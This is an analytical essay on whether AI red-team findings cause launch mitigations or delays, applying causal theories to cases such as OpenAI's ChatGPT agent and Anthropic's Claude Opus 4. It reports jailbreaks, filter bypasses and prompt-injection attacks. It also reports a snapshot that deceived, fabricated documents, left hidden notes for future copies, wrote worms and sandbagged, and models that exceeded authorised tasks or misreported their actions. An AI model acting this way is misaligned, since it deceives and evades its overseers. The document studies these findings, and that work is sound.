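# Did Red Teaming Cause the Change? Attributing AI Launch Mitigations and Delays to Red-Team Findings

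## How red teaming fits into a launch decision

An AI developer may report that testers found a flaw in a new model and that its engineers fixed the flaw before launch, but this sequence doesn't show that the finding caused the fix. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got around its block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", requests for harmless things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the block before it deployed the system. The finding clearly came before the fix, but the order would be the same if OpenAI's own staff had noticed the gap independently or had already scheduled a stronger filter.

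Those testers were red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find flaws before others do. Red teamers can be the developer's staff or outsiders, and OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since DALL-E 2 in 2022. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term back to at least the 1960s, when the US military had a "red team" stand in for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States. A finding is a specific flaw or risk that a tester reports to the developer. A launch change is any difference between the release the developer planned and the one it made.

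Expert red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and a finding that changes nothing has little value, so those who pay for it have reason to care whether findings cause launch changes. The question also matters for regulation. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times, and Feffer and colleagues doubted that so vague a practice could support legal requirements. It matters for public trust too, because the US standards agency NIST has pointed readers to company posts about security improvements made "as a result of" work by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and anyone reassured by those posts is relying on that causal claim.

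### Red teaming and neighbouring kinds of test

An internal evaluation is a test the developer runs itself, usually with a fixed task set and a score. The results appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, avoided an unsafe answer on 98.8% of test requests for restricted personal data. OpenAI can run the same test on its next model and compare the scores. A red teamer usually has no fixed task set and keeps trying different attacks until one works or time runs out.

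OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards and supplies data for building evaluations, from three other jobs given to outsiders. In an independent evaluation, an outside laboratory uses its own methods to make a claim about a capability. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's experiments instead of repeating them. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few organisations outside the large laboratories could run the worst-case retraining experiments themselves. The reviewers' comments changed the experiments, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others. In expert probing, which is less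 structured, specialists try their own scenarios and fill in surveys. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, they used a version that refuses nothing, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

These activities can change a launch in different ways. A claim about a model's capability may move the model into a higher risk category, with all the safeguards that category requires, whereas a working attack exposes a flaw that needs to be fixed.

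OpenAI's own usage is less tidy than this scheme, though. In the system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) described red teaming as open-ended discovery of risks and included under that heading Apollo Research's tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users do not share. The 2025 post counts Apollo's report on o1 as a third-party assessment. Feffer and colleagues found no settled definition in the six public exercises and 104 research papers they studied. Practitioners disagree too. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of contracted testing firms described simulated attacks to find technical risks, while a risk-management specialist described something closer to content moderation done in advance. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, and *A Systematic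 Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports the complaint that it lacks standard methods. So when a developer says only that "red teaming" prompted a change, readers cannot tell what kind of work prompted it.

It also leaves open who did the work. Red teams may be internal or external, and Ahmad and colleagues divide their methods into manual, automated and mixed. In automated red teaming, one model writes attack prompts, the target model answers, and a judge model decides whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI reported in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that it had used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. This was red teaming in which the developer tested its own product. Red-team findings can also become part of evaluations.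 For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts like the ones red teamers had written, and built automated tests from them. When an internal evaluation catches a flaw, the question that exposed it may therefore have come from an earlier red team.

### From checkpoint to launch

OpenAI has published enough to reconstruct the usual steps to a release, though other developers will name and order them differently. The process starts with a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The developer chooses which checkpoint testers get and how many safeguards to leave on. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testing a version without safeguards shows the model's underlying capabilities early enough to inform training, but later changes may make the findings obsolete, and testers can see every safeguard working only in the deployed product.

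For o1, external red teamers tested a near-final checkpoint and earlier snapshots of it, while the main safety evaluations used the version OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. OpenAI judged the changes between them too small to invalidate the earlier results. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, worked on an earlier checkpoint and had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. At this stage only the developer knows what it still intends to change, and outsiders learn which checkpoint the testers had only afterwards, if at all.

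Several groups then test the model at the same time. Security organisations attacked ChatGPT agent with prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page to hijack the agent) while OpenAI's internal red team was also testing it. For GPT-5, the AI Agent Index lists SecureBio on biological risk, Apollo on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), Pattern Labs on cyber misuse and METR on autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release, in addition to the evaluations and targeted red teaming. Each group knows its own results, but only the developer is placed to see them all and notice when two groups have found the same thing.

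A finding usually reaches the developer as a written record. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it commonly includes the prompts and outputs, the type of problem, a risk rating, and notes on how the tester chose that rating. The tester and developer both have this record, but the public normally does not. OpenAI's contracts require testers to get the company's written approval before publishing.

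During triage, staff decide whether an existing policy covers the reported behaviour and whether the behaviour breaks it. If no policy applies, they may write one or change what they want the model to do. Triage filters out many reports. In VentureBeat's account of ChatGPT agent, sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, of which sixteen exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Triage is also when the developer can best check whether a colleague had already logged the same problem, which largely determines whether the red team's report caused a later change. Testers may learn about such earlier findings in conversation with the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacked the company's biological safeguards from May 2025 until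 the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Publicly, OpenAI put the total number of detailed vulnerability reports at more than a dozen.

After red teamers report a weakness, the developer either fixes it or accepts the risk. AISI probed prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI probed again. Some reports led OpenAI to make engineering fixes in the product, some to fix how it enforced its policies, and some to further train the classifiers that flag forbidden content. Other weaknesses remained at launch. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch sensitive data for an attacker, compared with 75% for Operator, an earlier browsing agent, running on the o3 model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with monitors, confirmation requests and network limits around the model, which that test did not measure.

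Testers can confirm that a developer's repair works only by retesting it. The Decoder reported that AISI developed a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Even a successful repair can be hard to interpret from outside. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that after OpenAI fixed the flaws its red teamers found, readers of the system card couldn't tell how hard the next flaw would be to find. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming a "performative exercise" when an organisation does not track, prioritise, fix and recheck its findings.

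The evidence next goes to a review body. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which assigns risk levels. For ChatGPT agent, it found the biological safeguards sufficient based on an internal Safeguards Report. The company then decides whether and how to launch, and commercial timing and legal advice can influence that decision without the testers knowing. Feffer and colleagues worry that an internal team has conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while an external team that would recommend it often lacks the power to block one.

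The system card comes at the end of the process, though most outsiders see it before anything else. The ChatGPT agent card publicly summarizes the Safeguards Report, but OpenAI left out the specific prompt-injection attacks and the resulting fixes to avoid guiding future attackers. Statements from government testers add less independent confirmation than one might expect, because both NIST and the UK AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' own posts for details of what had changed.

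### Kinds of launch change

The smallest launch changes are technical repairs, such as patching a classifier or correcting a setting. OpenAI made this kind of repair after AISI found ways for malicious content to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Retraining the model or adding an unplanned safeguard takes more work. After red teamers found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI used their data to build mitigations and tests for any departure from the preset voices.

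Other changes limit what the product does or who may use it. ChatGPT agent launched without ChatGPT's memory function, and its terminal could make only a narrow set of downloads. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reserved the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. A developer can also delay or cancel a launch. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, all of which found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. OpenAI did withhold a model in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had shown the model going beyond its authorised tasks and misreporting what it had done. The article credits OpenAI's own testing and mentions no outside red team.

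Some apparent launch changes may not be changes, because a release has changed only if it differs from an earlier plan. OpenAI says it switched memory off because of prompt injection, but does not say that it had planned to release the agent with memory on. "Watch Mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user becomes inactive, came from Operator, so a finding about the new agent is very unlikely to explain its origin.

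Small technical fixes are the easiest changes to trace to a red-team finding, because the report describes a specific attack, the patch blocks it, and someone can test the attack on the versions before and after. A fix that comes soon after the report is further evidence. CAISI reported two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that, combined with a hijacking attack, let an intruder take control of the user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This was probably not a launch change, since CAISI was apparently testing the released product by then, but it is the kind of evidence one would hope to find for a launch change.

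A delay has no content that can be matched to a red-team finding. A later release date is equally consistent with a red-team finding, a failed internal test, a lawyer's objection or a shortage of computing capacity. Even with GPT-6.1 Astra, where the company publicly gave its reason, other events could also have contributed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that OpenAI had just halted training and tool use for its most capable models after a different model got past its network limits, and that AISI had found the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, more prone than older ones to unauthorised attacks in simulation. A patch may need only an engineer and a reviewer, but postponing a flagship model requires many more people to agree, and they may do so for different reasons.

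## What it means for a finding to cause a change

The claim that a finding caused a launch change rests on a counterfactual, which is how the release would have gone if nobody had reported the flaw. David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built a theory of causation on such alternatives. Drawing on David Hume's remark that without the cause the effect would never have existed, he defined one actual event as causally dependent on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, identifies this idea with the but-for test that lawyers use, in which a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened.

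### The but-for test and where it fails

Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant that reads its user's email, and an instruction hidden in an attachment can make the assistant forward private messages to a stranger. A contracted red team reports the flaw, engineers add a filter that removes such instructions, and the company then releases the assistant with the filter. If nobody else would have noticed the flaw before the release, the report is a but-for cause of the filter.

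To judge whether the report caused the fix, the right comparison is a Monday on which the assistant still has the flaw, every other test is still on the calendar, and the red team happens to miss the problem. This follows Lewis, who keeps history as it was until just before the event in question. In his example, if a barometer's reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong and the air pressure would have been the same. If we instead reasoned that no report would mean no flaw, and that without a flaw nobody would have added a filter, then the report of any real flaw would be a cause of the fix, even a report that nobody at the company opened.

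The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have led to the same filter. Suppose the developer's staff had planned to test the same trick on Friday, and would have added the same filter before launch if the model failed. The filter would then have been added even without Monday's report, so the report fails the but-for test. Yet the engineers added the filter because of the report, and the hole was already closed when staff ran their test on Friday. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome before another cause that would have produced it.

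In a variant without the Friday test, a second red team reports the same flaw on the same Monday, and either report alone is enough to get the filter built. This is called overdetermination. Neither report is a but-for cause, because the filter would have been built without it, so the filter seems to have no cause. Real findings do overlap, as they did for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, so the problem isn't only theoretical. Lewis declined to rule on evenly matched causes because he had no firm opinion about them that a theory would have to match.

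He answered pre-emption by defining a cause as something linked to its effect by a chain of dependent steps. Suppose a manager reads Monday's report and strikes the attachment trick off Friday's test. On Tuesday an engineer opens a repair ticket, which depends on the report. The filter depends on the ticket, because with the trick gone from Friday's test, nothing else would have prompted a filter. The report therefore caused the filter through the ticket, even though the filter would have arrived without the report.

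This fails if Friday's test is left unchanged. Without the ticket, the test would have exposed the flaw and the engineers would have built the filter anyway, so there is no link from the ticket to the filter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) classes such cases as late pre-emption, and treats pre-emption as the most serious problem for Lewis's theory.

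A chain of causes can also link a change to a much earlier event. OpenAI built automated tests for DALL-E 3 from prompts modelled on those of its red teamers. If such a test later found a flaw, then under Lewis's theory the original red team would be a cause of the repair. Some philosophers doubt that causation always passes down a chain in this way. In an example by Ned Hall, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking lets him keep walking, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to keep walking.

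### NESS and Halpern-Pearl

Lawyers need a way to identify causes when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed what is now called the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to the legal scholars Hart and Honoré and the philosopher Mackie. To apply the test, one identifies a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome, then checks whether the set would still be sufficient without the event in question.

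Under the NESS test, a report is a cause of a change if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the change. Suppose two red teams report the same flaw at the same time, and the company adds a filter. One sufficient set contains the flaw, the first team's report and the company's practice of fixing what red teams report. Without the report, the rest of the set no longer guarantees a filter, so the report is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second team's report. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) adopts NESS partly because it handles overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough without the others.

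Monday's report also passes in the pre-emption case, but the Friday test is harder to exclude. The flaw, the planned test and the company's practice of fixing failures also look sufficient together, which would make a test that exposed nothing a cause of the filter. We can exclude the Friday test by adding another element to the set, that the flaw is still there on Friday. The flaw was gone by then, so the full set never occurred and the Friday test doesn't count as a cause.

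The result then depends on how completely one describes a set of conditions before calling it sufficient. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the NESS test, as usually stated, does not define sufficiency. In its example of a poisoning, the list of conditions also has to include the victim's lack of immunity. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the related criticism that the test needs causal sufficiency, not merely logical sufficiency. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) accepts this criticism but keeps the test, restating it in Pearl's mathematical language.

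Despite this, NESS still has support among lawyers. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought Wright's analysis was an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, claims that academics generally accept NESS and that courts that know of it increasingly do too, though he is an interested party.

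Halpern and Pearl took a different route. They describe a situation by variables and by structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on the others. For the launch with a Friday test, let R be 1 if the red team reports the flaw and T be 1 if the internal test is on the calendar. H is 1 if that test exposes the flaw, F is 1 if the assistant launches with the filter, and each is 0 otherwise. The equations are:

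H = 1 if T = 1 and R = 0; otherwise H = 0.

F = 1 if R = 1 or H = 1; otherwise F = 0.

The actual values are R = 1, T = 1, H = 0 and F = 1. To apply the but-for test, we set R to 0 and work through the equations. H becomes 1 and F stays at 1, so the report fails the test.

Halpern's 2015 version of the definition has three conditions. First, the supposed cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, some change to the cause must remove the outcome while we hold some set of other variables at their actual values. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, which stops "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from being the cause of a fire. In the email assistant example, the internal test did not expose the flaw, so we hold H at its actual value of 0. Setting R to 0 then makes F 0, so the report is a cause. Setting T to 0 doesn't change F, whichever variables we hold fixed,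 so the Friday test isn't a cause.

Two earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, also allowed other variables to take values they never had, and this led to odd results. Suppose a red team writes up a flaw, a manager forgets to forward the report, and an internal test then exposes the flaw and prompts the fix. The 2001 definition, unlike the later versions, counts the unread report as a cause, because it would have prompted the fix if the manager had forwarded it and the internal test had missed the flaw.

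The verdict on two simultaneous reports is more qualified under the 2015 definition. Changing only one report leaves the filter in place, so both have to change for the outcome to differ. The pair is therefore the cause, and each report is only "part of a cause". The verdicts on the invented launch are as follows.

| Version of the launch | But-for test | NESS test | Halpern's 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
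| One red team reports the flaw and nobody else would have found it | The report is a cause | The report is a cause | The report is a cause |
| The red team reports on Monday; an internal test would have exposed the flaw on Friday | The report is not a cause | The report is a cause | The report is a cause |
| Two teams report on the same day and either report is enough | Neither report is a cause | Each report is a cause | The two reports together are the cause |
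| Two teams report and the company acts only on two matching reports | Each report is a cause | Each report is a cause | Each report is a cause |

The disagreement in the third row is smaller than it looks, because it depends partly on which variables the model includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the outcome came about can turn part of a cause into a full cause. If the company records whether one report or two prompted a fix, perhaps because two reports bring in more engineers, then each report is a cause in its own right in a model that includes that distinction.

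That flexibility is also a weakness. Suppose the filter was coming in any case, and the finding only moved it from the regular monthly update into an emergency patch. Most people would hesitate to say that the finding caused the filter. In a parallel example that Halpern discusses, an engineer switches a train to another track, but the train still arrives at the same station. Under his definition, whether the switch caused the arrival depends on which variables are in the model. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the fault is general, because the device that lets counterfactual theories handle overdetermination and pre-emption gives wrong answers about switches. If Friday's test was certain to run, the equations for the email assistant have the same form as those for a simple switch, so we can't tell from them whether the red team caused the filter or only changed how it came about.

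*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, so he aims only to show that his is useful. For launch changes, the choice of definition depends on why someone is asking. NESS and Halpern-Pearl suit questions of credit, such as whether the red team's work led to the filter. Someone deciding whether to pay for red teaming needs the but-for answer. If Friday's test would have led to the same filter before launch, users would have received the same product without the red team, even if the red team deserves credit for the filter.

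### Four things "led to" can mean

When a developer writes that red teaming "led to" a safeguard, it may be claiming that the change would not have happened without the finding. This but-for claim is false if something else would have produced the change before launch, such as an internal test that already contained the same attack or a filter that engineers had already scheduled. The claim can still be true if something else would have produced the change only after launch, because a launch change is a difference in the release itself.

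A weaker claim is that the change would have come later without the finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by Jonathan Bennett in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. By common sense, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Similarly, Monday's report may have caused the assistant to get its filter on Thursday instead of the following Tuesday, without causing it to get a filter at all. The weaker claim is false if the filter would have arrived just as soon without the report. That can happen even when the report clearly sped up the decision, because engineers often hold finished repairs for the next scheduled build.

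Developers may also mean that the change would have been weaker or different without the finding. The DALL-E testers who used "visual synonyms" may have caused OpenAI to strengthen its block on explicit images, but they did not cause the block itself, which already existed. That claim would be false if a planned upgrade would have covered the same requests just as well. One could turn it into a but-for claim by treating the stronger block as a separate event that would not have occurred without the testers. Lewis resisted doing this as a general rule, because if any difference in timing or manner made a new event, a dinner that slowed the poison in a man's body would be a cause of his death.

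Lewis's later theory, from 2000, is more useful here. In it, causes influence whether, when and how an effect occurs, and one looks for that influence by varying the supposed cause slightly. For example, one can ask whether the engineers would have built a different filter if the red team had reported instructions hidden in calendar invitations instead of attachments. If they would have built the same general filter whatever the team reported, the content of the finding probably did little to shape the filter.

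Finally, the claim can mean that the finding was one of several reasons for the change. Suppose a launch committee votes four to one for a delay, and one of the four voted that way only because of a red-team report. Without the report the delay still passes, three votes to two, so the finding is not a but-for cause. It is a cause under NESS, because that member and two others form a majority that would fail without the member's vote. Under Halpern's 2015 definition it is part of a cause. The claim is false if the committee had decided before the report arrived, or if every member would have voted the same way without it.

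This claim is the easiest of the four to defend, and it can be true even if the release would have been identical without the finding. Choosing one reason to mention is a separate step. Lewis observed that people call something "the" cause of an event because it is unusual, under human control, or just what they want to talk about, and his theory does not cover that choice. A system card that mentions only the red team may therefore be right about one cause but omit others that mattered as much.

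### The probability of necessity

Outsiders seldom know for certain what a company would otherwise have done, so it helps to put the but-for claim as a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, or PN, as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Under two assumptions it can be worked out from how often the outcome follows with and without the cause:

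PN = [P(change given finding) − P(change given no finding)] / P(change given finding)

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning launches with and without a finding do not differ in other ways that affect how likely the change is. It also assumes that a finding never prevents a change that would otherwise have happened.

Suppose, with invented figures, that many launches involve a model with the same kind of flaw. Developers make the change in 95% of launches where a red team reports the flaw and in 60% of launches where it does not. Then PN is (0.95 − 0.60) / 0.95, or about 0.37. Out of 100 launches with a finding, 95 include the change. If there is no confounding, 60 of the 100 would have included it without the finding. If findings never prevent changes, all 60 are among the 95. The other 35 included the change only because of the finding, and 35 is about 37% of 95. So if we know only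 that a launch had both the finding and the change, the chance that the change needed the finding is about 37%.

PN is below one half even though the finding raised the rate of change by 35 percentage points, because the rate rose by a factor of only 1.58. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a cause to more than double the rate of harm before they hold a defendant responsible, because doubling pushes PN above one half. Here, PN would pass one half only if fewer than 47.5% of launches without a finding included the change.

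Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case that had neither. Red teaming looks far better on this measure, which with the same figures is (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.88. A developer can therefore say truthfully that a finding would have fixed most of the launches that went out with the flaw, even though a critic is also right that most of the changes that followed a finding would have happened anyway.

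Both assumptions can fail. A finding might prevent a change if it showed that a planned safeguard was easy to get around and the developer scrapped it. If findings can prevent changes, the figures no longer determine PN exactly, but Tian and Pearl's bounds still put it between 0.37 and 0.42. PN reaches 0.42 only if the five launches out of 100 that did not change would all have changed without the finding. In that case, 55 of the 95 changes would have happened anyway, and the other 40 would have needed the finding.

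Confounding does much more damage. If red teams mostly report obvious flaws, other staff would have caught many of them too. Suppose that 80 of the 100 launches with a finding would have included the change without it, instead of 60. Then only 15 of the 95 changes needed the finding, and PN falls to 0.16. If red teams mostly report obscure flaws, so that only 30 of the 100 would have changed anyway, PN rises to 0.68. Tian and Pearl's general formula corrects for this by adding a term:

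[P(change given no finding) − P(change if nobody made the finding in any launch)] / P(finding and change)

If half of all launches have a finding, the obvious-flaw case gives (0.60 − 0.70) / 0.475, or −0.21, which accounts for the drop from 0.37 to 0.16. The probability of a change if nobody made the finding in any launch is hard to estimate. It takes either an experiment or a good argument that the launches being compared are alike. An experiment could withhold some findings from developers, but few companies would agree to this for serious flaws.

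PN measures only the but-for claim. The 63% of changes that would have happened anyway include some that the red team did prompt, but that an internal test would otherwise have prompted. The simple formula also doesn't cover changes that would only have been weaker without the red team. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends it to graded outcomes, such as the chance that a launch with a strong filter would otherwise have had a weak one or none, although without strong assumptions this too yields only a range. The 0.37 figure describes a typical launch. Dated records from a particular launch can raise or lower it substantially, and Bayesian methods are the way to weigh that evidence.

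### Choosing the comparison

Each of these calculations compares a finding with an alternative, and the answer can depend on which alternative is used. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving without it caused her illness, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer concludes that a full causal claim has four parts: a cause, an alternative to that cause, an effect and an alternative to that effect.

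The narrowest test of whether a finding caused a launch change compares what happened with what would have happened if the red team had done its work but missed the flaw or failed to report it. The 0.60 figure is based on this comparison, which suits the question of whether a particular report mattered.

Comparing the launch with one that had no red team at all also removes the team's other findings, its conversations with engineers, and any care that staff took because they knew the red team was coming. If only 45% of launches would have included the change without a red team, PN rises from 0.37 to about 0.53. The two figures measure the effects of different things, so neither corrects the other.

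A manager with a fixed budget has to compare the red team with spending the same money on internal tests. If 85% of launches would have included the change with internal tests, PN is only about 0.11. Internal tests might even do better than the red team, at 97% for instance. The formula then gives a negative number, which can't be a probability. The assumption that the cause never prevents the change has failed, because in some launches choosing the red team over internal tests would have prevented it. A developer could therefore be right that its red team's report was essential, even if the money would have been better spent on internal tests.

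### Changes without findings

Red teaming can also change a launch without producing any finding. This anticipation effect occurs when developers fix flaws because they expect someone to test for them. Suppose the engineers behind the email assistant learn in March that an outside team will attack it in April. They spend the rest of March building a filter to block instructions hidden in attachments, and when the team tries that attack in April, it fails. The red team has no finding about attachments to report, but the assistant might have launched without the filter if nobody had arranged the test.

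The cause still came before the effect here, because the engineers acted after learning of the booking in March. But an outsider who looks only for findings will miss the effect, and one who counts findings may get its direction wrong, since a red team that frightens engineers into careful work will have less to report than one they ignore. The "no finding" comparison does not reveal the effect either, because the engineers on those launches were also expecting a red team.

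A claim that engineers built a filter in anticipation of the red team can be false. They may have finished the filter before they heard about the red team, or may never have heard about it. They may have been worried about real attackers, who would have found the assistant soon after launch and given them the same reason to act. An engineer's memory of having "prepared for the red team" is weak evidence by itself, because preparing for the public involves much the same work.

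Developers may also be less careful when they expect testing. A team short of time might leave the attachment problem alone because it trusts the red team to catch anything serious. If the red team then reports the flaw and the engineers fix it, the report passes the but-for test, but only because the engineers, expecting red teaming, put off a repair they would otherwise have made earlier.

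## When internal testing found the same problem

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a real example of staff and a red team finding the same flaw. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception. In its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic published Apollo's summary, including the advice not to deploy that snapshot "either internally or externally", and added that its own staff had already seen much the same behaviour.

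### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In most of its tests, Apollo gave the snapshot a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) telling it to pursue some goal "at any cost". When deception helped with the goal, the snapshot deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept deceiving when asked about it afterwards. It fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but advised against deploying it because it schemed so often.

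Anthropic wrote that these findings "largely mirrored" its own observations, and it attributed most of them to over-compliance with harmful system prompts. In one of its simulations, a snapshot whose system prompt made it a dark-web shopping assistant searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. In Anthropic's narrower test of harmful commercial uses, such as a medical advice app that sells sham products, early snapshots complied in almost every case.

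While investigating, staff discovered that they had mistakenly left out a dataset from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It was the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic restored it but did not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem also required several other changes to fine-tuning. On the test of harmful commercial uses, the final model returned to the much lower compliance rate of earlier Claude models.

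Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied instead on similar scenarios in its automated audits, in which a Claude-based agent plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. It concluded from these audits that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models.

Fortune (2025) and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) both reported Apollo's advice and made clear that it concerned an early version. Anthropic mentions no plan to release that version and was still training the model, so keeping the snapshot from the public was probably not a launch change, although readers could easily take these accounts to mean that Apollo had stopped a launch. The repair of the over-compliance is the change that needs explaining.

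Anthropic would very likely have made a similar fix without Apollo. A model that goes along with harmful instructions in almost every case is hard to miss, and Anthropic's own tests had exposed the over-compliance. Staff were investigating that problem when they found the missing dataset. They also trained the model on a few prompts from the automated audits to curb behaviour they had noticed early on. Anthropic's chapter on alignment testing does not describe training on Apollo's scenarios.

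The system card does not show which team found the problem first. Anthropic refers to observations it "had made internally", which suggests that its staff did not learn of the problem from Apollo, but it does not date those observations or Apollo's report. The case could therefore be one of pre-emption or overdetermination. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Apollo's report led Anthropic to assign more engineers to the repair, or how much the repair reduced the specific behaviour Apollo saw.

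"Largely mirrored" also allows for findings that only Apollo made, and sandbagging may be one. Apollo found that the snapshot could deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Anthropic found no significant signs of sandbagging in any snapshot. The two results are compatible, because Apollo built situations that rewarded sandbagging, while Anthropic mainly looked for signs of it in transcripts of its capability tests. If Apollo added a finding that Anthropic's staff would have missed, it is more likely to be the sandbagging than the over-compliance.

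### Redundancy or confirmation

A sceptic could argue that Apollo's report was redundant because Anthropic's staff knew about the problem, had reason to fix it and had their own tests to check the fix. On this view, users would have received much the same model without the report.

Apollo's report may still have made the repair more urgent by independently confirming the problem. When only one team has seen a behaviour, its scenarios may be so contrived that they produced it. Anthropic had such doubts about Apollo's tests, which used toy company names like "SocialMedia Co." and never used a typical prompt for a helpful assistant. That explanation is less plausible when two teams see the same behaviour in different tests. Apollo could also rank the snapshot against other frontier models it had tested. Despite its doubts, Anthropic called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet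 3.7, "highly concerning". If that comparison persuaded managers to put more resources into the repair, Apollo's report could be a but-for cause of a faster or more thorough repair, even though some repair was coming anyway. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

The confirmation may also have been less independent than it looks. Anthropic's automated audits included "honeypot" scenarios, which give a model an apparent opportunity to evade its safeguards, and Anthropic describes them as similar in spirit to Apollo's evaluations. Apollo had published its methods before it tested Opus 4. If Anthropic's staff borrowed from those methods, the agreement between the teams is weaker evidence that the problem was real, but Apollo's earlier research, though not its report on this snapshot, deserves some credit for the internal tests.

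Some readers of the system card were more troubled that Anthropic didn't bring Apollo back. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to receive such advice and then not hire Apollo for the final evaluations. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* explains why this might matter. In its author's experience, when an audit turns up many problems, nobody has time to look for the ones that are hard to find. Testers may also blame the obvious problem for behaviour with another cause. It concludes that a second outside assessment would have been worth nearly as much as the first, while agreeing that the released model was quite unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk.

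This is a good argument about marginal value, or what red teaming adds to the developer's other tests. Apollo spent much of its effort on the early snapshot documenting a problem Anthropic already knew about. If Apollo had tested the final model, where that problem was fixed, it would have spent the same effort looking for problems the internal tests had missed.

### Measuring overlap with capture-recapture

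One case isn't enough to show how often two teams find the same flaws. Anthropic provides a little more evidence. It told employees to spend at least an hour exploring near-final versions of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and they filed over 100 formal issues, split about evenly between the models. None raised a major new concern about alignment that Anthropic's existing evaluations had missed. Anthropic was right to call this only "weak assurance", because it doesn't say how many of the issues were major, and if only two or three were, complete overlap would be little evidence of how often two teams find the same flaws.

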